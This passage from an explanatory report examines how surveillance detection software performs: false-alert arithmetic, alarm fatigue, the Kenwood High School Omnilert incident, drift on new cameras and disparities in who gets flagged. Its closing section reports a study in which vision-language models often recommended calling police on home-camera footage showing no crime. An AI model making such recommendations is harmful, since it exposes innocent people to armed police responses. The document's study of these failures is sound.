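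Here b is 5 in 360,000, or 1 in 72,000. The table keeps recall at 90%, which gives 4.5 true alerts a day. For half the alerts to be correct, there can be only 4.5 false alerts a day, so the false-positive rate would have to be 4.5 ÷ 359,995, or about 1 in 80,000.

| Precision | False alerts a day | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 360 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 40.5 | 1 in 8,900 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 1 in 80,000 |
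| 75% | 1.5 | 1 in 240,000 |

Berlin reportedly wants the precision in the bottom row. Hamburg's first test, at 0.8%, was close to the top one.

The AUC hardly changes between the 1.2% row and the 50% row. If we draw each ROC curve as two straight lines that meet at the chosen setting, the area is 0.9495 in the first case and 0.9500 in the second. Both round to 0.95, although the first detector raises 80 times as many false alerts as the second. The AUC averages recall over every false-positive rate from 0 to 1, but this control room could only use settings with a rate of 0.001 or less.

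A different problem with precision figures from benchmarks is that they depend on the base rate. Street Scene's test footage has about 76 abnormal events an hour, while the invented city has one for every 1,200 hours of footage. A detector with good precision on the first could have very low precision on the second, even if it made mistakes no more often.

The city could raise the base rate by connecting fewer cameras. If ten of the 300 cameras record three of the five daily events, a system connected only to those ten would make 12,000 decisions a day, with 2.7 true alerts and 12 false ones. Precision would rise to 18% with the same software. But the system would miss the two daily events on the other 290 cameras, so it would find 54% of the city's events.

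### Frames, events and alerts

Research papers usually count frames, while operators deal with alerts. For example, an hour of video from one camera at 25 frames per second contains 90,000 frames. Suppose a fight lasts 40 seconds, or 1,000 frames, and the software flags 600 of them in three bursts, along with 300 frames in which nobody is fighting.

Counting frames, recall is 60%, precision is 67% and the false-positive rate is 0.34%. Counting events, recall is 100%, because there was one fight and the software found it. If each unbroken run of flagged frames raises one alert, the precision of the alerts depends on how the 300 wrong frames are spread out:

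| The 300 wrong frames | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 12 seconds | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 300 separate flickers | 3 | 300 | 1% |

The frame counts are identical in both rows.

Suppliers usually have several ways to reduce the number of alerts, such as merging those that come close together. In the first row, merging turns the three correct alerts into one, and precision falls from 75% to 50%, even though the operator has less to do and has lost no information. A supplier can therefore get a better precision figure by leaving the duplicates in. In the second row, merging can hide the fight. If the flickers come every 12 seconds and the software joins alerts less than a minute apart, the whole hour, including the fight, becomes a single alert.

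A minimum delay works better against flickers. If the software has to flag one full second of video before it raises an alert, none of the 300 flickers triggers one, and the 12-second run still does. But the software would also miss a real event that lasted half a second, such as a single punch, if nothing else in the scene raised the score.

Zones reduce false alerts because the software checks less of the picture. They also change what counts as a miss, because a fight outside the zone doesn't meet the system's definition. Recall by that definition can therefore stay at 90% while the software finds fewer of the fights in view. Zones can also add alerts, since a person who walks through three zones may trigger three alerts.

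Calculating a false-positive rate also requires counting the occasions without a fight, and that count depends on how often the software makes a decision. If the city's software decided once a second instead of once a minute, the same rate of 0.1% would mean about 21,600 false alerts a day instead of 360. Anyone who quotes a false-positive rate should therefore give the unit. False alerts per camera per day are easier to interpret, but they can still mislead. The invented detector produces 1.2 false alerts per camera per day, which is tolerable unless one person is responsible for all 300 cameras and so receives 360 a day.

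### Regions and tracks

*Street Scene* introduced two ways of scoring detectors that come closer to counting events in the right place. Both compare a box that a person has drawn around the anomaly with a box that the software has drawn:

> overlap = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one of them

Two boxes of equal size that half cover each other have an overlap of about 0.33. The researchers counted any overlap of 0.1 or more as a match, so the software only needs to get the location roughly right.

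The region-based criterion measures what share of the hand-drawn boxes in all frames the software matches. The track-based criterion first joins the boxes that belong to one anomaly, such as a jaywalker crossing the road, into a track, and counts the track as detected if the software matches at least a tenth of its boxes. Both criteria give a curve of detection rate against false boxes per frame. They need more detailed labels than a list of abnormal frames, and Ramachandra and colleagues note that the dataset includes identifiers for regions and tracks.

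If a jaywalker takes six seconds to cross, the dataset's 15 frames per second give 90 boxes, one per frame. If the software matches nine of them, the region-based rate is 10% and the track-based rate is 100%. The frame with the open car boot counts as a correct detection when only frames are scored, but under these measures it counts as a missed region and a false box.

The track-based criterion is more useful for a control room because it counts each jaywalker once, however slowly they walk. But a system gets full credit even if the nine matching boxes are the last nine, when the jaywalker has almost reached the pavement. The Home Office's i-LIDS tests were stricter, allowing only ten seconds for an alert. Noghre and colleagues list delay among the practical concerns that the field's metrics rarely cover.

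False boxes per frame also need to be converted to an hourly rate. At 15 frames per second, one false box in every 1,000 frames comes to 54 an hour from one camera. Merging would reduce that number if many of the boxes were on the same object.

### What a threshold costs

With a given detector, staff can usually reduce false alerts only by missing more events. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore making a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. If N is the number of decisions, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alert, then:

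> expected cost = N × [b(1 − r)M + (1 − b)fF]

The first part is the number of missed events multiplied by the cost of each, and the second is the number of false alerts multiplied by the cost of each. Suppose the city can choose between two settings.

| Setting | Recall | False-positive rate | Missed events a day | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 0.1% | 0.5 | 360 |
| Strict | 60% | 0.01% | 2 | 36 |

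Each day, the strict setting avoids 324 false alerts but misses 1.5 more events than the lenient one. The lenient setting is worth having only if a miss is more than 216 times as bad as a false alert (324 ÷ 1.5). A manager who chooses between them is judging whether a miss is that much worse, even if no one has calculated the ratio.

The same reasoning applies to a single alert. If p is the true probability that something is wrong, an alert is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means:

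> p > F ÷ (F + M)

For the passenger on the bench, a miss could lead to a death, while a false alert might lead to a short conversation with somebody waiting for a friend. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alert, staff should go over even when the chance of danger is only about 1 in 10,000. For an alert that sends armed police, F includes the risk to an innocent person, so p should be far higher.

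This formula is easy to abuse. A control room may count only its own losses, such as twenty seconds of an operator's time, and leave out what happens to the person on camera. It may also have too few staff to answer every worthwhile alert. The formula also treats the 360th false alert of the day as no worse than the first, which is wrong if operators stop paying attention.

An organisation can set two thresholds, a low one at which somebody looks at the picture and a much higher one at which somebody acts. The i-LIDS weightings similarly distinguished live alerts from recordings. Human review depends on this arrangement, which works only if the people who act know what the people who looked decided.

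### The operator's attention

The usual argument for detection software is that nobody can watch every screen. *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), an opinion from France's national human rights commission (CNCDH), describes a consensus on this point. But the operators who watch the screens must also check the alerts. At twenty seconds each, the invented city's 364 alerts would take an operator two hours a day. That is manageable, but the effect on the operator's attention may matter more than the lost time.

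Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that didn't matter, and it can undo the benefit of a sensitive detector. The officers in Mannheim who switched off the software lost that benefit entirely. If operators wrongly dismiss one in five genuine alerts, a software recall of 90% becomes 72% for the system as a whole.

In May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. Staff had received more than 50 security alerts since February, according to a legislative committee's report quoted by Good Morning America. Most were about "bailouts", in which undocumented migrants fled their vehicles near the school. The committee found that the alerts had "contributed to a diminished sense of vigilance", and that many teachers assumed a new alert was another bailout.

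The case is only indirect evidence about CCTV operators, because these were teachers with classes to run and the alerts didn't come from camera software. But 50 alerts in about four months is roughly three a week, far fewer than 364 a day. Most of the alerts concerned real incidents nearby, so they weren't technical false positives. Better detection wouldn't have helped, because the staff had learned that they usually didn't need to act on a correct alert.

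Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. A reviewer may confirm a false alert because the software raised it, or overlook a real event because the software didn't flag it. Fatigue makes a reviewer more likely to dismiss a false alert, while automation bias makes them more likely to confirm it, so nobody can predict what a reviewer will do from the software's error rates alone. A proper test would give operators the same footage with and without alerts, include events that the software misses, and keep real events as rare as they are on an ordinary shift. Keeping them that rare would require many hours of mostly uneventful footage.

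### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Maryland after football practice. He had put the empty packet in his pocket before police officers arrived and pointed guns at him. He told The Banner, a local news outlet, that they handcuffed him and bent him over the front of a police car. They searched him and found the packet.

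The officers had come because of Omnilert, software that searches camera footage for guns. This is object detection rather than behaviour detection, since the software is meant to find a weapon whatever the person holding it is doing. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police and a county councillor, gives the official sequence:

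| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

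The designated reviewers made the right decision within two minutes, but armed police still arrived 17 minutes later. Under the district's procedure, only the safety department should have called the police, and only after validating the alert. The principal and other administrators received alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes".

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated why the principal missed the cancellation of the alert. Its report, as quoted by The Banner, found that the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came as another text. Zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook" it, according to the report. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

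The notification had gone to fifteen people, ten of them in the police department. Each extra recipient might act on an alert after somebody else has cancelled it. If ten people each had a 1% chance of missing a cancellation, at least one of them would miss it about 10% of the time. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The investigators couldn't confirm that administrators had attended the original training, because nobody produced attendance records.

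Automation bias may have played some part, since the principal treated an enlarged picture from the software as worth reporting. But the principal may simply have seen something that looked like a gun. Three other people rejected the same alert, so not everyone deferred to the software. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reported that some of the police also had doubts, but by then officers had already pointed guns at Allen.

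An Omnilert spokesperson said that lighting and other image problems made the packet look like a gun, while the inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not just to the packet. Both could be true, because a detector trained on pictures of people holding guns may learn the grip along with the weapon. If so, the district's statement that "all alerts are based on objects, not individuals" makes the line between detecting objects and detecting behaviour sound clearer than it is.

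The inspector general's figures show that alerts rarely led staff to notify the police. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that Omnilert's own monitoring stage filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that went on to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required staff to notify the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would produce 400 alerts for the district and fewer than four police notifications. Some of the remaining alerts showed replica weapons or objects worth checking, so not all of them were technical false positives.

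Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. The students' lawyers explain in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* that they want a court to bar the county from using the software until the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. According to Matthews, the complaint also alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. If that were a true probability, nine in ten alerts with that score would show a gun, which is hard to reconcile with the inspector general's figures unless very few alerts scored so high. More likely, the number measured how closely the image resembled the software's training examples, without allowing for how rare guns are outside a school.

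Superintendent Myriam Rogers defended the district's use of the software three days after the incident, GovTech reported. Omnilert maintains that the software worked as designed by finding a possible threat and passing it to people for review. This is a reasonable defence of a low threshold if review can stop a false alert, but review did not stop the one at Kenwood.

Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over an alleged missed detection. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 alleges that the software was running but failed to detect the gunman's pistol before the first shots. A lower threshold might have helped, but only if the cameras had a clear view of the pistol and the software scored it too low. The complaint argues that Omnilert didn't adequately disclose how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting and distance.

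## What happens on a new camera or in changed conditions

Poor light or an awkward camera angle changes how footage looks. Even with perfect footage, a detector can make more mistakes if events become more or less common, or if people change their minds about what counts as abnormal. All of these changes could happen on one shopping street within a year.

The camera's image can change even when people behave as before, for example when leaves fall, wet pavement reflects light, or the council replaces orange street lamps with white ones. *Seasons in Drift* followed a single thermal surveillance camera for eight months and found that the performance of detection software varied most closely with temperature, humidity, the day and night cycle and how busy the scene was. *Decoupled Appearance and Motion Learning for Efficient Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Video* (2020) added artificial rain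 to the Avenue test footage and darkened it. Both changes reduced detection, as real rain did at the Paris Games.

In spring a nightclub opens, and fights go from one a month to four. The fights look the same, so the software still finds 90% of them, and it still raises, say, 100 false alerts a month. Precision rises from 0.9% to 3.5% because the base rate of fights has risen. If the club closes, precision falls again, and operators may think the software has got worse.

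On 1 June the council closes the street to traffic. A van driving along it at noon was normal on 31 May and is now forbidden, although the two clips could be identical. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language-guided Open-world Video Anomaly Detection*, call this concept drift. If v is the video and y its label, then:

> P(y | v) in training ≠ P(y | v) in use

The LaGoVAD paper gives the example of a hospital that wants alerts about missing masks during a flu outbreak but not at other times. More footage can't solve this problem. The paper proposes giving the software a written definition of abnormal behaviour along with the video, so that staff can edit the text without changing the model. However, when Song and Lee tested LaGoVAD, its scores hardly changed with the definition.

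### Sixty-four pairs

A new camera can bring all three changes at once. Rashidi's June 2026 audit, *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested what happens when software learns what is normal from one dataset and then scores another. The datasets were UCSD Ped1, UCSD Ped2, Avenue and ShanghaiTech. Rashidi used four frozen image encoders, which are networks already trained on general pictures and left unchanged for the test. Each encoder turned a whole frame into a list of numbers. The anomaly score again came from the frame's cosine similarity to the five most similar normal examples.

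Four encoders, four training sets and four test sets make 64 combinations, 48 of them across datasets.

| Encoder | Mean AUC, same dataset | Mean AUC, different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.706 | 0.495 |
| DINOv2 | 0.725 | 0.490 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.686 | 0.511 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.698 | 0.501 |
| All four | 0.704 | 0.499 |

On a different dataset, the average AUC was no better than guessing. To check whether the scoring method caused this, Rashidi tried a second detector, which fits a single bell-shaped distribution to the normal frames and measures how far a new frame lies from its centre. On the three datasets used for this check, the second detector's AUC fell from 0.704 to 0.497, and the original detector's fell from 0.707 to 0.505.

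The scores behind this average range from 0.340 to 0.714. The highest came from DINOv2 with normal footage from ShanghaiTech and test footage from Ped2. DINOv2 scored lower on Avenue (0.625), even with Avenue's own normal footage. Variety in the training footage seems to help a little. Models built on ShanghaiTech, which has 13 cameras, averaged 0.563 on the other datasets, compared with 0.431 for models built on the single walkway in Ped2.

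Ped1 and Ped2 share a definition of abnormal, but models built on Ped2 averaged only 0.461 on Ped1. A change in how the footage looks was apparently enough to cause the low score.

Rashidi attributes the AUCs below 0.5 to the new scene's ordinary background looking anomalous. But on a single fixed camera, an unfamiliar background should raise every frame's score by about the same amount, leaving the ranking unchanged. ShanghaiTech pools frames from 13 cameras, so a camera with an unfamiliar background and few anomalies could lower the AUC. This may partly explain why ShanghaiTech was the hardest dataset to transfer to, with an average AUC of 0.424.

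DINOv2 had the highest average on the same dataset and the lowest on other datasets, and Rashidi also concludes from this that the strongest encoder transfers worst. However, the four averages on other datasets differ by only 0.021, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

### 32,000 false alarms an hour

In the audit, the median was 31,931 false alarms an hour with the threshold set to catch 90% of abnormal frames. It was 26,406 on the same dataset and 32,456 across datasets.

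Rashidi counts every wrongly flagged frame as a false alarm and assumes 10 frames per second, so the maximum is 36,000 false alarms an hour. Software that flagged 90% of frames at random would catch 90% of the abnormal ones and raise 32,400 false alarms an hour. The cross-dataset figure therefore only restates the AUC of 0.5. The same-dataset figure is more informative, since it implies a false-positive rate of about 73%, which is very poor for a detector that has already learned the scene.

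Suppliers merge consecutive flagged frames into one alert, so a control room would not receive 32,000 separate alerts. If the software flags nine frames in ten, the result is close to a single alert that never ends. That is just as useless, but staff would notice within minutes and raise the threshold.

The detector is also deliberately simple. It shrinks each frame to 224 pixels and describes the whole picture at once, so a distant bicycle has little effect on the score. It uses no information about motion. Its best result on Ped2 was 0.901, while the next-frame predictor from 2017 reached 0.954. Rashidi accepts that detectors that are trained for the task or use several frames might do better. The audit is good evidence that general-purpose descriptions of whole frames don't transfer between scenes, but weaker evidence about other kinds of detector.

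A detector with 90% recall and a 73% false-positive rate would have a precision of 85% on Ped2, where 82% of the test frames are abnormal, but only 7% on Rashidi's ShanghaiTech sample, where 5.9% are abnormal.

### Detectors built to transfer

One way to cope with a new background is to remove it and keep only stick figures of the people in the video. *STEP* (2026) and *VQ-VAD* (2026) both train detectors to learn normal movement from stick figures, and test them on datasets not used in training.

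| Detector | Trained on | Tested on | AUC | AUC if trained on the test dataset's own footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *STEP* | ShanghaiTech | UBnormal | 0.824 | 0.906 |
| *STEP* | UBnormal | ShanghaiTech | 0.772 | 0.863 |
| *VQ-VAD* | CMU Panoptic | ShanghaiTech | 0.751 | 0.806 |
| *VQ-VAD* | CMU Panoptic | NWPU Campus | 0.615 | 0.617 |
| *VQ-VAD* | CMU Panoptic | HuVAD | 0.574 | 0.653 |

A detector trained only on UBnormal, which consists entirely of computer animation, reached 0.772 on ShanghaiTech without ever having processed real footage. The collapse in Rashidi's audit is therefore clearly avoidable in some cases. On NWPU Campus, the detector's score barely fell with the move, but it was already low. Some of that dataset's labels depend on the scene, which the detector's stick figures don't show.

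Detectors that work from pixels have had more mixed results. *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.561 when training on ShanghaiTech and testing on UCF-Crime, and 0.559 in the other direction, the best results among the methods it compared. But cycling on a walkway is labelled abnormal in ShanghaiTech, while UCF-Crime covers robberies, assaults and accidents, so even a perfect crime detector would do badly on ShanghaiTech's labels. UCF-Crime and XD-Violence have much more similar definitions of abnormal behaviour. *RefineVAD* (2025), trained on UCF-Crime and tested on XD-Violence, reached an average precision of 0.776, against 0.887 with full training on XD-Violence.

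*Towards Multi-Domain Learning for Generalizable Video Anomaly Detection* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) calls a difference in setting "scene discrepancy" and a difference in the definition of abnormal "abnormal conflict". For example, a pedestrian on the road is normal in UCF-Crime but abnormal in TAD, a dataset of traffic footage. If a developer simply pools the two datasets, the same behaviour has opposite labels.

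Their remedy gives each dataset its own final scoring layer, so that TAD's labels don't interfere with UCF-Crime's. During training, an extra classifier learns to recognise events that these layers score differently. They tested this on six datasets, each cut to 386 training videos.

| Training footage | Mean AUC over six test datasets | AUC on ShanghaiTech |
|---|---|---|
| One other dataset (average) | 0.614 | 0.492 |
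| The five other datasets, simply pooled | 0.704 | 0.494 |
| The five others, with the remedy | 0.760 | 0.604 |
| The same, plus 10% of the test dataset's training videos | 0.798 | 0.762 |
| The test dataset's own training videos only | 0.865 | 0.908 |

Some of the first improvement may come from the extra videos, since five datasets contain five times as many as one. Pooling did not improve results on ShanghaiTech, the dataset whose definition of abnormal behaviour differs most from the rest. A small amount of local footage improved those results far more than anything else, but it included labelled abnormal videos, which a station that has just installed its cameras may not have.

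Zhu and colleagues took a similar approach with normal footage. Their dataset, MSAD, covers 14 kinds of place, such as shops, trains and car parks, from about 500 camera views. They used it for few-shot adaptation, training a model to adjust quickly to a new scene from a handful of examples. Training consists of many rounds, each using ten samples from each of seven scenes.

An earlier few-shot method, trained on seven ShanghaiTech cameras, averaged an AUC of 0.539 on five other cameras on the same campus, and scored 0.265 on one of them. Training the same method on MSAD raised the average to 0.627, and a better way of choosing the rehearsal scenes raised it to 0.657. With both changes, the AUC rose from 0.574 to 0.704 on Ped2 and from 0.700 to 0.796 on Avenue. The score fell on one of the five ShanghaiTech cameras, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to labels that treat cycling and driving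 as anomalies.

Mumcu and colleagues point out that different scenes have no locations in common, so training one model for all of them doesn't lead it to learn what is normal at each spot. Adding more scenes can't fix this, so that information has to come from the camera itself.

### Updating a model of normality

The software could keep learning after installation. *Towards Adaptive Human-centric Video Anomaly Detection* (2024), which introduced HuVAD, took pose-based detectors trained on ShanghaiTech and updated them separately for each new camera, using unlabelled footage that was less than 1% anomalous. The updated models beat the original ones in 98% of comparisons, and beat models trained in the usual way on the new camera's footage in 82%.

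Compared with the usual training, updating raised one detector's AUC from 0.522 to 0.630 on one camera but lowered it from 0.672 to 0.655 on another, which overlooked a car park where security staff trained. These are the best results that updating achieved, and the operator of a live system couldn't identify the best version without labelled test footage.

Updating the software with new footage teaches it to treat harmless changes as normal, but that footage also contains the events it should detect, and it may learn to treat those as normal too. *AAD* (2018), a method for traffic cameras, describes a new object as anomalous for the first few moments and normal after that. This makes sense for a parked car but not for an abandoned bag, which becomes more worrying the longer it stays.

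Suppose that software on the shopping street counts how many people walk in the road each day and compares the number with a moving average, the baseline:

> new baseline = 0.9 × old baseline + 0.1 × today's count

The system raises an alert when the number of people walking in the road each day is more than 20 above the old baseline. For months the number is about 10, then it jumps to 50 and stays there.

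| Day | Baseline before the count | Count minus baseline | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 40.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 14.0 | 36.0 | Yes |
| 4 | 20.8 | 29.2 | Yes |
| 7 | 28.7 | 21.3 | Yes |
| 8 | 30.9 | 19.1 | No |
| 30 | 48.1 | 1.9 | No |

If builders have put up scaffolding and the council has fenced off a safe path in the road, the software raises seven unnecessary alerts and then adapts, as it should. But the counts would be the same if drivers had started parking on the pavement and forcing people with pushchairs into the traffic. The alerts would still stop after a week, even though the danger continued. By day 30 the count would have to exceed 68 to raise an alert, compared with 30 at the start.

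Slower updating doesn't resolve this. If today's count had a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the alerts would continue for 69 days, which is better in the pushchair case but much worse for anyone watching the scaffolding. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) calls the problem "drift-anomaly ambiguity" and describes it as inherent wherever normal behaviour changes and anomalies also occur.

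A common safeguard is to stop updating the baseline while something looks abnormal. *Efficient Zero-Shot Video Anomaly Detection via Signal-Aware Adaptive Fusion (SAAF)* (Dawoud and Khan, 2026) describes software that sends a frame to a vision-language model when the frame's difference from recent footage exceeds the running average by a set number of standard deviations. The software leaves the average unchanged whenever it sends a frame.

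On the shopping street, this rule would keep the baseline at 10 and raise an alert every day until the scaffolding came down. It would also miss a gradual change. A count that rose by one a day would never be more than 10 above the baseline, so it could climb from 10 to 50 in 40 days without an alert.

The rule also depends on the video starting with normal activity. In one of Dawoud and Khan's test videos, a robbery is under way in the first frame. The software built its baseline from the robbery and sent few of the later frames to the language model. The model gave those frames high anomaly scores (0.7 to 0.9), so the fault was in the updating rather than the model's scoring.

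Vision-language models can similarly end up training on their own mistakes. Some methods sample several answers about a clip and treat the majority answer as correct. This can amplify errors, according to *Test-time Reinforcement Learning for Anomalous Video Understanding* (2026), whose own method trains on only some of the clips.

Updating a model only on normal data may not improve detection, even when every anomaly is excluded. In *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied time series instead of video, but their detectors use reconstruction error, as video autoencoders do. They compared a realistic rule, which updates the model on data with low anomaly scores, with an ideal one, which uses the true labels to exclude every anomaly. The realistic rule clearly improved detection in 27 of 180 combinations of dataset, settings and random starting point,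 and the ideal rule did so in 90.

The updates made the models better at reconstructing the data they learned from, but that doesn't guarantee better detection. On one dataset, the ideal rule lowered the area under the precision-recall curve by almost nine percentage points on average.

A person can also decide what the software may learn. *Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2020) describes a detector that can update within seconds from footage newly labelled as normal. An operator watching the shopping street could approve the path round the scaffolding but not the one round the parked cars. But an operator could also mark the parked cars as normal just to stop the alerts.

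## Who gets flagged

Surveillance software can affect some groups more than others for four reasons. The definition of abnormal behaviour may describe something that one group does more often. The detector may make more mistakes about one group. The cameras running the software may be in places where one group spends more time. And after an alert, the operator may be more willing to pursue some people than others.

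The definition, the detector's mistakes and the placement of cameras together determine who triggers an alert. For any group:

> chance of being flagged = exposure × alert rate

Exposure is the chance that a member of the group passes a camera running the software. The alert rate is the chance that someone who passes it triggers an alert:

> alert rate = qr + (1 − q)f

Here q is the share of the group whose behaviour meets the definition, and r and f are the detector's recall and false-positive rate for that group. The chance that somebody follows or questions a person is the chance that the person is flagged multiplied by the chance that an operator acts on the alert.

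Modest differences in camera exposure, alert rates and follow-up can multiply into a large one. If members of one group are twice as likely as members of another to pass a camera, 1.5 times as likely to trigger an alert when they do, and twice as likely to be pursued after an alert, they are six times as likely to end up talking to a security guard.

### A perfect detector on the bench

Suppose the software watching the platform bench never makes a mistake, so r is 1 and f is 0 for everyone. The alert rate then equals q. If 1% of commuters and 60% of rough sleepers stay on the bench for more than ten minutes (both figures are invented), the rule flags rough sleepers 60 times as often. Better cameras or more training footage can't change this, because every alert is already correct.

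Staff might not notice that the rule flags rough sleepers far more often than commuters. If 10,000 commuters and 20 rough sleepers pass through the station in a day, the rule flags 100 commuters and 12 rough sleepers. A supervisor checking the list would see that nearly nine in ten alerts were about commuters. But rough sleepers make up only 0.2% of the people in the station and 11% of those flagged.

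A more lenient rule can increase the disparity. Suppose the homelessness charity persuades the operator to raise the limit to twenty minutes, and that 0.1% of commuters and 50% of rough sleepers stay that long. The rule now flags fewer people in both groups, but it flags rough sleepers 500 times as often as commuters.

Whether any of this is unfair depends largely on how staff respond. Rough sleepers are more likely than commuters to need help, so a higher alert rate may be appropriate if staff offer them shelter, but if staff move them on, the same alerts become a way to clear homeless people out of the station. Some alerts single out a group on purpose. TfL had one for wheelchair users at Willesden Green, which has no lift, so that staff could offer assistance. The UCSD datasets also single out wheelchair users, but only because they were uncommon on a campus walkway.

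### Homeless people in France and London

Homeless people triggered alerts in both the French and the London trials, for different reasons. In France, the detector for abandoned objects sometimes classified people who were sitting or keeping still as abandoned objects. The Comité d'évaluation noted that these false positives affected homeless people in particular, and considered them more serious than the software's errors with benches and bins.

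The same software could also fail to find a bag's owner if they were sitting down, partly hidden behind the luggage, or wearing a colour close to that of the floor or wall. Someone who spends the night on a station floor among their belongings may meet all three conditions.

The Comité d'évaluation gives no count of people mistaken for objects. SNCF recorded 168 false positives for abandoned objects during the Olympics and attributed 94 to station furniture and 35 to things like reflections and puddles. That leaves 39 for all other causes, including people.

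At Willesden Green, the "person on floor" alert correctly flagged rough sleepers and beggars at both entrances, because they were on the floor. TfL's review describes the alerts as a chance for staff to provide "care and assistance", but it doesn't report how often anyone went to help. The bench rule raised 1,953 alerts during the trial, including some that staff triggered as tests. TfL published no breakdown of who was on the bench, so no real figure can replace the invented 60.

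The two problems need different remedies. A supplier could reduce the French errors by training the software on more footage of people sitting on floors. At Willesden Green, better detection of people on floors would only have produced more alerts for rough sleepers. TfL would have had to change the definition, for example by requiring the software to detect a fall first. The French decree did specify a fall, but the software tested in France had trouble distinguishing people who had fallen from people who had chosen to sit or lie down.

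### Whom the detector misses

Most of these systems have to find a person before they can time a wait or recognise a punch. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on images from cameras mounted on cars. Annotators had labelled the pedestrians by apparent age and gender and, in one American dataset, by skin tone. These are the average shares of people that the detectors missed:

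| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. Li and colleagues suggest this is because children take up less of the picture. The same problem probably affects cameras high on a station wall, though the percentages may differ. The difference in miss rates between men and women was negligible by day but significant at night for six of the eight detectors.

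The average difference by skin tone was not statistically significant. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often, by 2 to 4 percentage points. The four detectors designed for pedestrians showed no significant difference. The comparison included only 789 people with darker skin, and the study had no labels for disability.

*FACET* (2023), a benchmark for fairness in computer vision, found a small difference in the other direction. It counts a person as found if the detector's box overlaps enough with one drawn by hand. With a required overlap of 0.5, one detector's recall fell from 99.0% for the lightest of ten skin tones to 98.2% for the darkest, so the share of people missed nearly doubled, from 1.0% to 1.8%. With a stricter overlap of 0.75, recall fell from 93.3% to 90.1%. The position of the box matters for rules that use zones,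 because a misplaced box can make the system register a passenger as on the track when they are not.

A teenager whom the software fails to detect avoids a loitering alert, but the same failure is dangerous if a child climbs down onto the track, because the software won't raise an alert. Children can also trigger too many alerts, as they did at the Willesden Green ticket gates.

### Missing tests

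There appears to be no published test of whether violence detectors or video anomaly detectors flag some groups more than others. The software in Mannheim, for example, reduces people to stick figures, which leave out skin colour and clothing but keep the way a person moves. There is no public evidence on whether it raises more false alerts for people who walk with crutches or wave their arms when they talk.

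The nearest available evidence is about photographs of faces. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) applied two anomaly detection methods to two sets of face images and checked whether particular groups were overrepresented among the anomalies. Across all combinations, the methods treated more than 70% of the 222 groups fairly. Less than 2% of groups fared badly every time.

More often, a group fared badly with one method on one dataset. When an autoencoder scored the CelebA dataset, people with beards were 3.2 times as common among the anomalies as among the normal images, but they fared reasonably well in the other tests. Autoencoders reconstruct unusual features badly, so the same could happen to a group that seldom appears in a station's training footage. But results vary so much between combinations of method and dataset that a supplier can't assume a detector is fair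 at one station because a similar one was fair at another.

Detectors trained on labelled clips carry a different risk. For example, CNCDH, the French human rights commission, says the software might associate hoods with danger if people in the worrying training scenes often wear them. CNCDH considers it almost impossible to find such associations inside a trained model, and calls the bias check that the French trial required impracticable. But it thinks users could detect discrimination in the results, and should be required to.

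Showing that the software treated someone unfairly would require a record of who triggered the alerts. The French systems logged only the date, time, camera and type of event. The organisations then deleted the video on their normal schedules, which ranged from 24 hours at RATP, the Paris transport operator, to 30 days at the police prefecture. An auditor would have had to label the people in the video before it was deleted. Deletion protects passengers' privacy, but it also removes the evidence needed to check for unfair treatment.

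### "Should the police be called?"

Researchers have tested vision-language models more directly for this kind of bias, because anyone can give such a model a picture and a question. For *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024), Jain, Calacci and Wilson used 928 Amazon Ring home security videos that residents had posted on Ring's neighbourhood app in 2019. They gave up to ten frames from each video to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The prompt described "an unfamiliar person near someone's home" and asked either whether a crime was happening or whether the police should be called.

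Human annotators found a theft or break-in in 39% of the videos. The models rarely reported one, yet they often recommended calling the police even when the annotators had found no crime.

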